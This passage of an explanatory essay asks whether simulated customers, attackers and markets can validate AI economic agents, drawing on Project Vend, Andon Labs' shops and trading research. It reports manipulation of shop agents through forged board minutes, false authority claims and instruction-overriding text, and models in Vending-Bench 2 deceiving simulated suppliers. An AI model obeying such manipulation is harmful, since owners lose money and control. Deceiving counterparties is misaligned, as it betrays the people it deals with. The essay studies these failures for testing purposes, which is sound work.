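The study has other limitations. It is a single-author preprint about one service, in a setting where, as Chen notes, people often refuse indirectly. A language model judged every message, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones, although a model from a different developer found a similar gap between the two groups. Chen tested one message at a time, so the study doesn't show how a whole conversation with a simulated customer would end.

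### How training can reward pressure

A simulator is of little use for testing a sales agent if its customers lose interest for the wrong reasons, even if their average level of interest is right. Chen therefore looked at what the agent had done just before each of 595 messages. After a sales pitch, 45% of real replies weighed up the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were close, at 3.5% and 4.7%. When the agent pushed to close the sale, real customers resisted in 18.9% of their replies and simulated ones in 10.7%. This comparison doesn't depend on sorting customers by outcome, so it avoids the problem with the two biases. However, Chen reports it only for the ordinary prompt.

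The difference matters most when a developer uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on simulated customers. Suppose the developer gives the agent one point if a customer considers the purchase after a push to close, and takes away three if she resists, because customers who feel pressured tend to complain. Leaving her alone scores zero. In Chen's data, 41.4% of real replies and 52.1% of simulated ones weighed up the purchase after such a push, so its average score is

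with real customers: 0.414 − 3 × 0.189 = −0.15

with simulated customers: 0.521 − 3 × 0.107 = +0.20

An agent would learn to push if trained on simulated customers and to hold back if trained on real ones. The point values are invented, but the result would be the same for any penalty between about 2.2 and 4.9 points.

The effect would be less clear if the developer rewarded only completed sales. Simulated non-buyers were no more likely than real ones to be about to buy, so pressure might not produce a sale immediately. It could still produce one later, since a customer who keeps asking about the price gives the agent more chances to sell. Testing the trained agent on the same simulated customers would probably not reveal the problem, because they rarely object to pressure.

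### What customers would pay

A vending agent affects its customers mostly through prices, and retailers already use simulated people to set prices. The Straits Times' *AI shoppers get first say in South Korea's retail race* describes companies that use AI-generated shoppers to fine-tune prices before a product goes on sale.

*AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger in the *Journal of Marketing Analytics*, in which people stated the most they would pay for each of four products. A randomly drawn price could then determine whether they bought the product. *How High is Our Willingness to Pay?* (Oetzel and Luppold, 2024) explains that the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a well-known procedure of this kind, gives people a reason to answer honestly. Their stated maximum only decides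 whether they buy, and the random draw sets the price, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating their maximum.

Oetzel and Maiberger then had OpenAI's GPT models answer as people with matching characteristics. The simulated average was about 86% above the human average for a chocolate product, below it for earplugs, and only about 3% above it for a glass bottle. Some prompts included a price range that the human participants never saw. Removing the range changed the answers substantially but did not consistently bring them closer to people's. The researchers used different GPT versions for different products, so it isn't clear how much of the variation comes from the products.

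Even for the bottle, the simulated answers had a different spread from the human ones and led to different pricing results. In an invented example, ten simulated customers would each pay up to $2.00 for a drink that costs the shop $0.50. The agent charges $2.00 and expects a profit of $15.00. If five of the real customers would pay up to $1.00 and the other five up to $3.00, the average is still $2.00, but only five buy and the shop makes $7.50. It would have made $12.50 by charging $3.00.

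Simulated answers often vary too little. etailment's *Fünf Einkäufer aus dem Chatbot* describes a test in which the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions compared 500 American consumers with 500 simulated ones based on GPT-4. The two groups agreed fairly well on general criteria such as price and material, but their answers differed on 75% of the questions about soft drinks. The simulated consumers overrated big brands, and their answers varied less.

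A high correlation with human answers doesn't rule out such errors. Intellicia, a company that sells synthetic consumers to Korean retailers, claims a 91.2% correlation with a survey of 500 people. But if every simulated customer were willing to pay exactly 86% more than the matching real one, the correlation would be perfect even though the prices they accepted would be too high.

### The case for simulated people

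Simulated consumers have done well in some comparisons with people. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) has a model say in its own words whether it would buy a product, then converts the answer into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. According to PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90 accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent*, the researchers tested this method on 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses. The simulated answers reached 90% of the agreement that people's own answers show when a survey is repeated. With GPT-4o, the similarity to the human distribution of ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.72 when the model converted its own answers into ratings. So some poor results may come from how researchers ask the question.

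*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) found that even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, gave realistic estimates of what people would pay for household products and computers. It compared the model's estimates with those from studies in which people chose between hypothetical products. People in such studies usually say they would pay more than they actually do, so a simulator that matched their answers perfectly would have the same error. Matching survey answers is useful to a company that would otherwise run a survey, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent will do to real customers.

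Detailed information about real people can make simulations of them more accurate. PYMNTS's *The End of Focus Groups?* describes how researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,000 people for two hours each and built a simulated version of each person. The simulated people's answers to personality tests and social surveys were 85% similar to the real people's. They did less well on behavioural tests such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), which estimates how much money people would want for giving up various goods, also found that detailed information about people improved accuracy considerably, while changes to the prompt helped only a little.

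Researchers have applied the same idea to conversations. Zhou and colleagues cite SimulatorArena, a study of conversations with AI assistants, which found that simulators given user profiles agreed better with human evaluations. Chen describes RealUserSim, which bases its simulated users on 7,275 profiles from real chats but studies how people communicate, not how they decide. Google's ConvApparel collected 4,146 conversations between people and AI shopping assistants. Simulated users still differed from real ones, even when the prompt told the simulator to quit if it became too annoyed. Real conversations are clearly a good source for how customers talk, but there is much less evidence that using them makes simulated customers' decisions more realistic.

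Prompting may also help more than the experiments by Zhou and Chen suggest. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the calibration error for some of the groups where it had been largest. A company with good records of its own customers could probably improve on a standard simulator, though it would have to test the improved simulator on conversations it had not used to build it.

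Simulated customers can be useful alongside real ones. *Large Language Models for Market Research* acknowledges a significant gap between simulated and human answers, and proposes using simulated answers to supplement human data. Zhou and colleagues suggest something similar for testing agents. A developer could compare many agents on simulated customers, then have people attempt a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. If the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same, the developer has some reason to trust the cheaper simulated results.

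This would be a sensible way for the vending company to check whether its agent can handle a refund. It would reveal less about whether customers give up, because people who are paid to play a customer have a reason to finish the conversation. To study that, the company could apply Chen's method to its own records, comparing what its customers wrote next with what simulated customers write after the same messages. But those records contain only situations that its staff or an earlier agent created, so the company would have no record of how customers respond to the situations that a pushier or slower agent creates.

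## Counterparties that learn to exploit the agent

Some of the people who deal with the vending company's agent will look for ways to profit from it. A customer who notices that the agent refunds anyone who complains twice can complain twice every week and tell her colleagues to do the same. She is responding to this particular agent, so the company's records from before it was deployed could not contain her behaviour.

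An adaptive counterparty observes the agent and changes its behaviour to gain from it. It searches for a weakness, repeats whatever works, and may tell others. Ordinary customers may forget order numbers, write in another language or lose their tempers, but they would do so with any agent. A scripted adversary, such as a dishonest supplier in *Vending-Bench 2*, tries to cheat by a method that the test's designer chose in advance. Even if a language model plays the supplier and improvises during a negotiation, each run starts afresh, so the supplier can't use what worked in earlier runs.

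### Average loss and best response

Let a strategy be a complete plan for dealing with the agent, including what to say after each possible reply. Write L(c) for what the agent loses to a counterparty with strategy c, and G(c) for what that counterparty gains. If the simulator draws strategies from a distribution D, a large number of runs estimates

average loss = sum over all strategies c of D(c) × L(c)

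Someone who sets out to exploit the agent wants the strategy c\* with the largest G(c), rather than one drawn from D. Game theorists call c\* the best response to the agent. Against it, the agent loses L(c\*).

If the simulator rarely or never produces c\*, the average loss can be close to zero even when L(c\*) is as large as the agent's whole budget. More runs make the estimate of the average more precise but give almost no information about L(c\*). The k in the ratio bound can become enormous, because a message that simulated customers almost never send may become the one every dishonest customer sends.

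A counterparty's best response is the one that benefits it most, which is not necessarily the one that harms the shop most. A thief, for example, wants the goods and has no particular interest in bankrupting the owner. Real customers also rarely find the exact best response, but people who keep trying, remember what worked and copy one another will tend to move towards it.

### From one accident in 10,000 to a regular income

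In an invented example, the vending company's agent has one flaw. An unusual way of phrasing a complaint makes it refund $50 for a purchase that never happened. Customers who aren't looking for the flaw use that phrasing in 1 of 10,000 conversations. If the company simulates 3,000 conversations with customers like these, the probability that the flaw never shows up is

0.9999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 74%

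By the rule of three, the company would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations go wrong. With 20,000 real conversations a year, it could expect two false refunds costing $100 in total.

The same 20,000 conversations give an 86% chance that at least one customer stumbles on the flaw. Suppose one does, realises what she has found, and makes a false claim every week. The phrasing works nine times in ten, and each week everyone who knows about it tells one more person. Over seven weeks these customers make

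1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 claims

About 114 of them succeed, and the company pays out roughly $5,700, though it had claimed that the agent would lose no more than $5,000 in a year. The agent has not changed since the test, and the test's results were accurate for the customers it sampled.

An attentive bookkeeper would probably stop this before the seventh week. But a customer can find flaws faster if, instead of waiting for an accident, she varies a request that the agent refused and sees what changes. If she knows which model the agent runs on, she can rent the same model and try thousands of phrasings without the company seeing them. At one cent per trial, 10,000 trials cost $100, which two false refunds would cover. Her copy will be imperfect because she doesn't have the agent's instructions, but she can check the most promising phrasings on the real agent.

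Identical copies make the problem worse. If a company runs the same agent in 10,000 shops, a phrasing that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others, whereas a trick that fools one human cashier may fail on the next. But the company can repair every copy at once, which nobody can do with cashiers.

People already sell exploits against human customer service. *Having Your Cake and Eating It* (Sun, Oest and colleagues, 2021) studies "concession-abuse-as-a-service", in which fraudsters on underground forums sell their skill at extracting refunds and replacements from retailers. Buyers can therefore benefit from a weakness in a shop's procedures without having to find it themselves.

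### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a shop for real customers, who had months to study it. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the shop was a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers (played by Andon Labs staff) and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

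The employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much less firm about money. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and others then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away for free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When one employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

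One employee's light-hearted request for a metal cube set off a run of orders for metal objects. The agent quoted prices without finding out what the objects cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with better models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products, and counts this among the most effective changes. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

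The shop also gained a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Afterwards, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the entire revenue in both cases. Measuring only discounts would have made the change look like a great success. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

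Part of the improvement came from a change in the customers' behavior. Anthropic reports that staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent, Claudius, for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius accepted the claim. After a further suggestion, it announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual chief executive of the business, and the people running the project had to intervene.

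A product engineer also proposed a contract for a large amount of onions, to be delivered in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it fell, the engineer would pay the shop. A rise to $1.00 would have cost the shop $140. The more serious problem was that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed this out. It isn't clear whether the engineer was setting a trap, but few designers of a simulated economy would have thought to include an onion futures contract.

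Because the customers' habits change, it is hard to judge from the shop's profits how well the agent resists manipulation. If discounts fall, the agent may have become firmer, or customers may have stopped asking. To tell which, a tester would have to count attempts as well as successes, and the later attempts would have to be as skilful as the earlier ones.

### The newsroom test

By late 2025 the employees' attacks had slowed, and Anthropic thought the novelty might be wearing off, so it offered the agent to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. The paper's columnist Joanna Stern wrote an account, which the Greek newspaper *To Vima* republished. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge bolted to it. It had no door locks, customers paid on the honour system, and Stern stocked the shelves.

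The first version of the agent again ran on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages on an absurd story about the machine's past, until the agent declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another journalist then accused the agent of breaking a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

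After a week, the newsroom got the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while this agent turned down price cuts and special requests. The reporter who had sent the 140 messages then returned with forged company documents, including the minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to these, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions. The two agents discussed this, Cash accepted the board's authority, and everything was free again.

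The second version might well have passed if Anthropic had tested it with the first week's tricks. Instead of repeating them, the reporter attacked the authority of Cash, the supervisor that now stood between her and the free goods. No script written during the first week could have included this attack, because Cash was not yet in the newsroom.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals because accumulated messages filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. If so, a short conversation with one simulated customer would not reproduce the failure.

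### Losses that nobody worked for

Agents also lose money through operating errors that would happen even if nobody tried to exploit them. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent, Claudius, for a time told people to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

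The two businesses that Andon Labs opened in 2026 have provided many more examples. One is a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The founders told Observer that they wanted to find out what the agent could and couldn't handle, and to use the results to improve their benchmarks. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes an early mistake. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the staff policy it had written. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run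 Store* (2026) suggests that in September the shop was still losing money and had no customers when a journalist visited.

An AI agent called Mona, at first based on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which has human baristas. An Associated Press report carried by PBS said the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening in mid-April. Futurism, citing the same report, wrote that the agent had by then spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that a screen in the café showed a starting sum of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), with 18,486 kronor left in June. The two starting sums don't agree, and neither set of figures separates trading losses from the cost of opening. That cost may have been considerable, since PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* mentions a $13,000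 deposit among the agent's first tasks.

The agent itself caused much of the reported waste. Willison (2026), quoting a post by Andon Labs, lists orders for 120 eggs for a café without a stove, 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. According to Futurism, Andon Labs staff attributed such errors to the model's limited context window. The agent also booked an event for 150 people without telling the baristas, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let the driver in.

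By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. One barista told Nextgov that the manager had become more controlling. It now checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. The café had no buns on the day of the visit because the agent hadn't ordered any. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese news site, reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. The agent had stopped buying any fresh food to avoid throwing away unsold pastries, and people who came in for lunch walked out. The café lost their business even though none of them was exploiting the agent.

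An agent that mistakenly over-orders in one week out of ten will probably continue at about that rate while conditions stay the same, whoever its customers are. A tester can therefore estimate the rate by sampling, and a simulated shop with plausible stock and deliveries is a reasonable place to do it. Exploits, unlike such errors, have no stable rate because they become more common as more people learn that they work.

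Counterparties can also exploit an agent's errors. If an agent quotes prices before checking its costs, a customer who notices can buy metal cubes from it below cost. When the café's agent made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. An unscrupulous supplier could learn from those emails that the agent over-orders, and start charging heavily for cancellations.

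### How far the field tests can be trusted

The difference between these losses and a *Vending-Bench* score does not measure the simulation gap, because nobody ran the same agent, with the same tools and instructions, in both the simulation and the real shops. The real shops also had different products, different costs and far more complicated customers. Even Project Vend was partly staged, since Andon Labs itself acted as a wholesaler in the first phase.

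The customers were also unusual. The journalists had been invited to test the machine, and many of Anthropic's employees treated attacking it as a game. Both groups had plenty of time and risked nothing by lying to it, whereas someone who forged board minutes to steal from an ordinary shop could go to prison. But they stood to gain only snacks and amusement. A professional fraudster might be able to steal enough to live on, and would be unlikely to lose interest after a few months. The journalists' success rate could therefore be higher or lower than that of real customers.

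The agents were not well protected either. Anthropic says it did not add sophisticated guardrails or classifiers (programs that screen messages for attempts at manipulation) in either phase. The head of its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find flaws, told Stern that the newsroom model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. The models also date from 2025, and a current one may detect a forged set of minutes.

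The tests are much better evidence that exploitable flaws existed and that ordinary people could find them. The journalists and most of the employees needed only the chat channel. In the newsroom, the first version failed within days, and the second was giving everything away before the three weeks were over. Anyone whose safety case assumes that customers can't find such flaws would have to explain what has changed since then.

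Unlike simulations, real-world tests burden outsiders. The café's agent sent the Stockholm police a permit application with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned it for revision. Willison objects that the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part, and argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. This is a good reason to look for exploits in simulation first.

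### Sellers that study a buying agent

Sellers can also exploit shopping agents, and researchers have tested this in controlled experiments. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents an open-source environment from Microsoft in which agents for consumers and businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and pay, all with synthetic data. The researchers gave some businesses manipulative tactics, such as invented credentials, false claims of popularity, and text written to override the buying agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, but with GPT-4o, the overriding text could redirect every payment to the manipulative business.

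This result alone doesn't show that an agent based on Sonnet 4 is safe from manipulation. Sonnet 4 and its successor ran Claudius in the second phase of Project Vend, when staff persuaded it to accept a vote it had no evidence for. The two results don't contradict each other, because selling snacks on Slack is a different job from choosing a supplier. The experiment also used tactics fixed in advance, while the employees could keep talking until something worked.

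A counterparty can exploit an agent without lying to it. *Magentic Marketplace* also found that buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Sellers who discovered this would have reason to reply instantly and spend less on quality. In a test where sellers don't adapt to the agent's habits, the bias might do the buyer very little harm, because the first offer would be about as good as any other. It would do more harm if the worst sellers learned to reply first.

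In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' position, price, rating and labels. All the models they tested preferred products in the top row, but different models favoured different columns. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those the platform endorsed. The researchers then let a seller's agent make small changes to a product's description after seeing how the buying agents chose. In some cases, these changes substantially raised the product's market share.

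Real sellers have a strong incentive to tune their product descriptions to consumer agents. These agents run on models that anyone can rent, so a merchant can test a hundred descriptions overnight. a16z's advice to merchants shows that this tuning has begun. A new description can help everyone if it tells the agent something true and useful, but the buyer loses out if it raises sales only because of a quirk in the model.

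Counterparties also adapt to protect themselves. Andon Labs reports that all three new models in the September 2026 runs of *Vending-Bench 2* deceived their simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol, whose average score was then the second highest of any model, kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real wholesaler that was cheated this way would probably demand payment in advance, refuse further orders or sue. Unless the simulated suppliers do the same, the score includes the profit from cheating but omits most of the resulting losses.

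### A strong Go program with a fatal blind spot

The board game Go is a useful test of whether a more realistic simulation would have caught all of these failures, because Go can be simulated perfectly. A program trains and competes under exactly the same rules, so its opponents can do nothing in a real match that they couldn't do in training.

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing millions of games against itself and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, yet it plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until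 it is too late to save the stones.

The trick also worked on other superhuman programs without further training. A human expert learned it and used it to beat such programs without a computer's help. The trick was therefore easy to pass on, even though it took a lot of computing to find. The phrasing that wins a false refund is also easy to pass on.

KataGo did play well against strong opponents, but that record did not protect it, because strong opponents try to play good Go, which rarely leads to that position. The flaw has also been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including training KataGo on the attack and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

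The comparison with a shop is limited because the attackers could play against KataGo as often as they liked and use its network in training, which a shop's customers normally can't do. In Go, one side's gain is also always the other's loss, while most of a shop's customers are happy with a fair trade. The result still shows that an agent can perform well on average, even in a perfectly accurate simulation, and have a flaw that opponents can exploit. It doesn't show that every economic agent has such a flaw or that anyone would find it.

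### Simulating the attacker

Defenders of simulation can reply that the test could include adaptive attackers. A developer can instruct a language model to extract free goods from the agent, show it the agent's replies, and reward it for whatever works. This is worth doing because such an attacker can run all night, costs little, and does no harm to any real supplier. The flaws it finds are real flaws in the agent, and the developer can fix them before a customer finds them. The Go researchers found KataGo's weakness this way.

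A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a simulated attacker makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. By the rule of three, its probability of success per attempt is below 1%, with 95% confidence. But an attacker who succeeds in 1% of attempts and makes 100 of them gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

The tester needs about 5,800 failed attempts to show, with the same confidence, that a campaign of 100 attempts would succeed at most 5% of the time. Even that many is enough only if the real attacker is no more skilful than the simulated one and learns nothing from one attempt to the next.

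That assumption has failed badly in a neighbouring field. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences against attempts to make language models ignore their rules or follow instructions planted by an outsider. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence and put far more effort into them. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, which showed that the low rates in the earlier tests had reflected weak attacks.

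The attacker can also use only the moves that the simulator allows. A forged document fooled the newsroom agent, and a simulated attacker limited to short text messages could not have discovered that attack. An attacker that runs on the same model as the agent might also fail to think of attacks that the agent fails to recognise. Anthropic noticed that Seymour Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, presumably because both ran on the same underlying model. It therefore seems wise to use several different models, and some people, as attackers.

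A search that finds no exploits still has some value. A tester can give the simulated attacker advantages that a real one would lack, such as the agent's full instructions, access to its private notes, and unlimited attempts with no risk of arrest. If skilled people and several strong models all fail with those advantages, the company has a fair argument that a casual attacker will fail too. But that argument depends on the test's attackers being stronger than the real ones, and real attackers improve. In a year, they will be able to rent newer models and will have had a year's practice talking to the agent. By contrast, a refund limit enforced by the payment system would limit losses even from a flaw that nobody had found.

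## Prices and markets that respond to the agent's own actions

An agent can change the market around it even if nobody tries to exploit the agent. If the vending company's agent buys up a wholesaler's stock of cola, the next case may cost more. If it cuts the price of a can, the kiosk next door may cut its own. Premise 3 of the company's argument is that the real market responds to these actions in the same way as the simulated market. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where exchanges record every order and professional investors usually test a strategy in simulation before risking money on it.

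### Three ways to simulate a market

The simplest simulator replays recorded prices, so the agent's trades don't affect them. Traders call this backtesting. Another design calculates the market's response from a fixed rule, as *Vending-Bench* does with its sales formula. In the most elaborate design, prices emerge from many simulated traders, each reacting to the current state of the market.

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares market replay with a simulation of interacting traders by placing one large order in each. A stock exchange keeps an order book, which lists outstanding offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers to sell, so the price jumps.

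Balch and colleagues replayed an hour of real orders in a simulated exchange and inserted a purchase twice the size of the best offer. They did this 100 times, at different moments. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders did not react to the added purchase.

The interactive market had 100 simple simulated traders, who chose at random whether to buy or sell and based their prices on an estimate of the stock's value. Balch and colleagues ran each simulation with and without the large order, using the same random numbers, so any difference between the two runs came from the order. In this market, the price settled at a new level after the large order, because the order changed the other traders' holdings and the prices they saw, and they adjusted their own orders in response.

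A strategy refined on replayed data may look better than it is. A crude backtest lets the agent buy any quantity at the last recorded price, so an agent that finds a profitable pattern can exploit it at any scale. In a real market, its own orders might remove the pattern.

But Balch and colleagues don't conclude that interactive simulation is better. The lasting price change it produces agrees more closely with existing models of large orders, but it is unclear how realistic the simulated traders are. Nobody can run a real market twice, with and without the same order, to settle the question.

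### How far an order moves the price

Market impact is the change in price caused by the agent's own trades. A single order reveals little about it, since the price also moves for other reasons, so researchers average over many orders. The averages follow a fairly simple pattern called the square-root law:

price change ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is how much the price typically moves in a day, and Y is a constant that researchers estimate from trading records. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, and the law applies to their combined size.

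Suppose Y is 1 and daily volatility is 2%. An agent whose order makes up 0.01% of the day's volume moves the price by

1 × 2% × √0.0001 = 0.02%

If 1,000 copies of the agent trade the same way on the same day, they make up 10% of volume and move the price by

1 × 2% × √0.1 ≈ 0.63%

This can turn a profit into a loss. If the price follows the law throughout the order, the average extra cost is two thirds of the final price change. Suppose each copy expects to earn 0.10% on the money it trades, before this cost. A single copy pays about 0.01% and keeps most of its profit. The 1,000 copies pay about 0.42% and lose about 0.32%. A test of one copy would correctly show a profit, but the company would lose money if it deployed all 1,000.

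Recent studies support the law, although researchers have long disagreed about whether the exponent is exactly one half everywhere or varies between markets. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), a complete survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, gives very precise evidence that the exponent is one half across stocks. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) finds the same exponent for Apple shares, with a Y of about 0.7, or about 0.34 after a correction for the way it reconstructs large orders from anonymous data. A Y of 1 is therefore somewhat high. With a Y of 0.5, the two price changes would be 0.01% and 0.32%, and the 1,000 copies would still lose money.

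### Realistic order books with unrealistic responses

A designer can write the law into a simulator as a fixed rule. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) builds an artificial market on a direct description of price impact, with parameters fitted to real data, which is a better basis than AutoVend's invented elasticities. But an agent's costs in such a market only reflect the designers' rule, so a tester can't use them to check whether that rule is right for an unusual order or day.

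Another approach trains a neural network on real order messages to generate the next message, much as a language model generates the next word. The network is not given a rule for how prices should respond to a large order. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five such generators learn this from the data, using five stocks on the US exchange NASDAQ.

The researchers gave each generator a stretch of real messages, then inserted 100 small purchases and let it produce all the other messages. They spaced the purchases to make up 10% of the orders that traded immediately. They then repeated the test with sales and took half the difference between the two price changes, which cancels any drift that would have happened anyway. They also ran each test with the inserted orders hidden from the generator, so that the orders still used up offers in the order book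 but the generator couldn't react to them.

In tests by Nigmatulin and colleagues, all five generators reacted to orders on all five stocks. The price moved at least three times as far when the generators could see the orders as when they couldn't. A plain replay, included as a control, produced no impact law.

However, the reactions were unrealistic. The exponents relating price change to order size ranged from 0.63 to 1.21 instead of 0.5. Doubling an order doubles the price change at an exponent of 1, but raises it by about 41% under the square-root law. For shares in the chipmaker AMD, the coefficient Y was between 2.2 and 8.6, which is four to seventeen times its usual real value of about 0.5. After a real large order ends, the price change typically shrinks to about two thirds of its peak within one or two times the order's duration, and to about half after ten times the duration. None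 of the generated markets showed a credible recovery, and in four of the five generated AMD markets, the price kept moving in the order's direction after the order had ended.

An agent trained in a simulator that exaggerates the cost of trading could learn to buy simply because buying raises the price, even though the exaggerated cost would seem to encourage caution. This can happen if the agent values its shares at the current price. Its purchases push the price up, so the shares it bought earlier show a profit. That profit would remain in these simulators, whereas much of it would disappear in a real market as the price fell back.

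A tester also cannot choose a simulator by how realistic its order messages look. Models that imitated real order messages more closely tended to have less realistic exponents for Microsoft shares but more realistic ones for Google shares.

Nigmatulin and colleagues suggest that short memory may be the cause. The generators were trained on stretches of 500 to 4,000 messages, but a full test order lasted 12,000 to 73,000, so they may not have retained the price from before the order began. Models with longer memories might do better. The study also covers only one month, one exchange and one trading rate, and its figures for real markets come from earlier research, not from the same five stocks.

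### When people adjust to a new rule

A simulator can fit past records perfectly and still mispredict the effects of a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) about the equations governments estimated from past data to predict what new policies would do. He objected that the relationships in those data depended on what people expected under the old policy. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately kept inflation high to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear.

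The same thing can happen with a vending machine. In an invented example, one operates five days a week and sells ten cans a day at $2.00. Each can costs the owner $1.00, so the weekly profit is $50.00. The sales records include a few days with unannounced discounts to $1.70, and on each of those days the machine sold 16 cans and made a profit of $11.20. An agent that learns from these records cuts the price every Friday and predicts a weekly profit of $51.20. Once customers notice the pattern, six who would have bought earlier in the week wait for Friday. The profit on each of their cans falls from $1.00 to 70 cents, which brings the weekly total to $49.40, less than without discounts.

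The records were accurate, and a simulator built on them would predict other weeks under the old policy very well, but the records include no customers who knew a discount was coming. Lucas's critique suggests that a tester should model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as what people want and what they can afford. The tester could simulate customers who remember last Friday's price and can decide to wait. But the tester would have to guess how many would wait, because customers had no reason to wait under the old policy.

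Machine-learning researchers study a related effect called performativity, in which a decision rule changes the behaviour or data it was built on. Perdomo and colleagues gave it a formal treatment in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear when rule θ is in use. A rule θ\* is performatively stable if

θ\* has the lowest average loss on data from D(θ\*)

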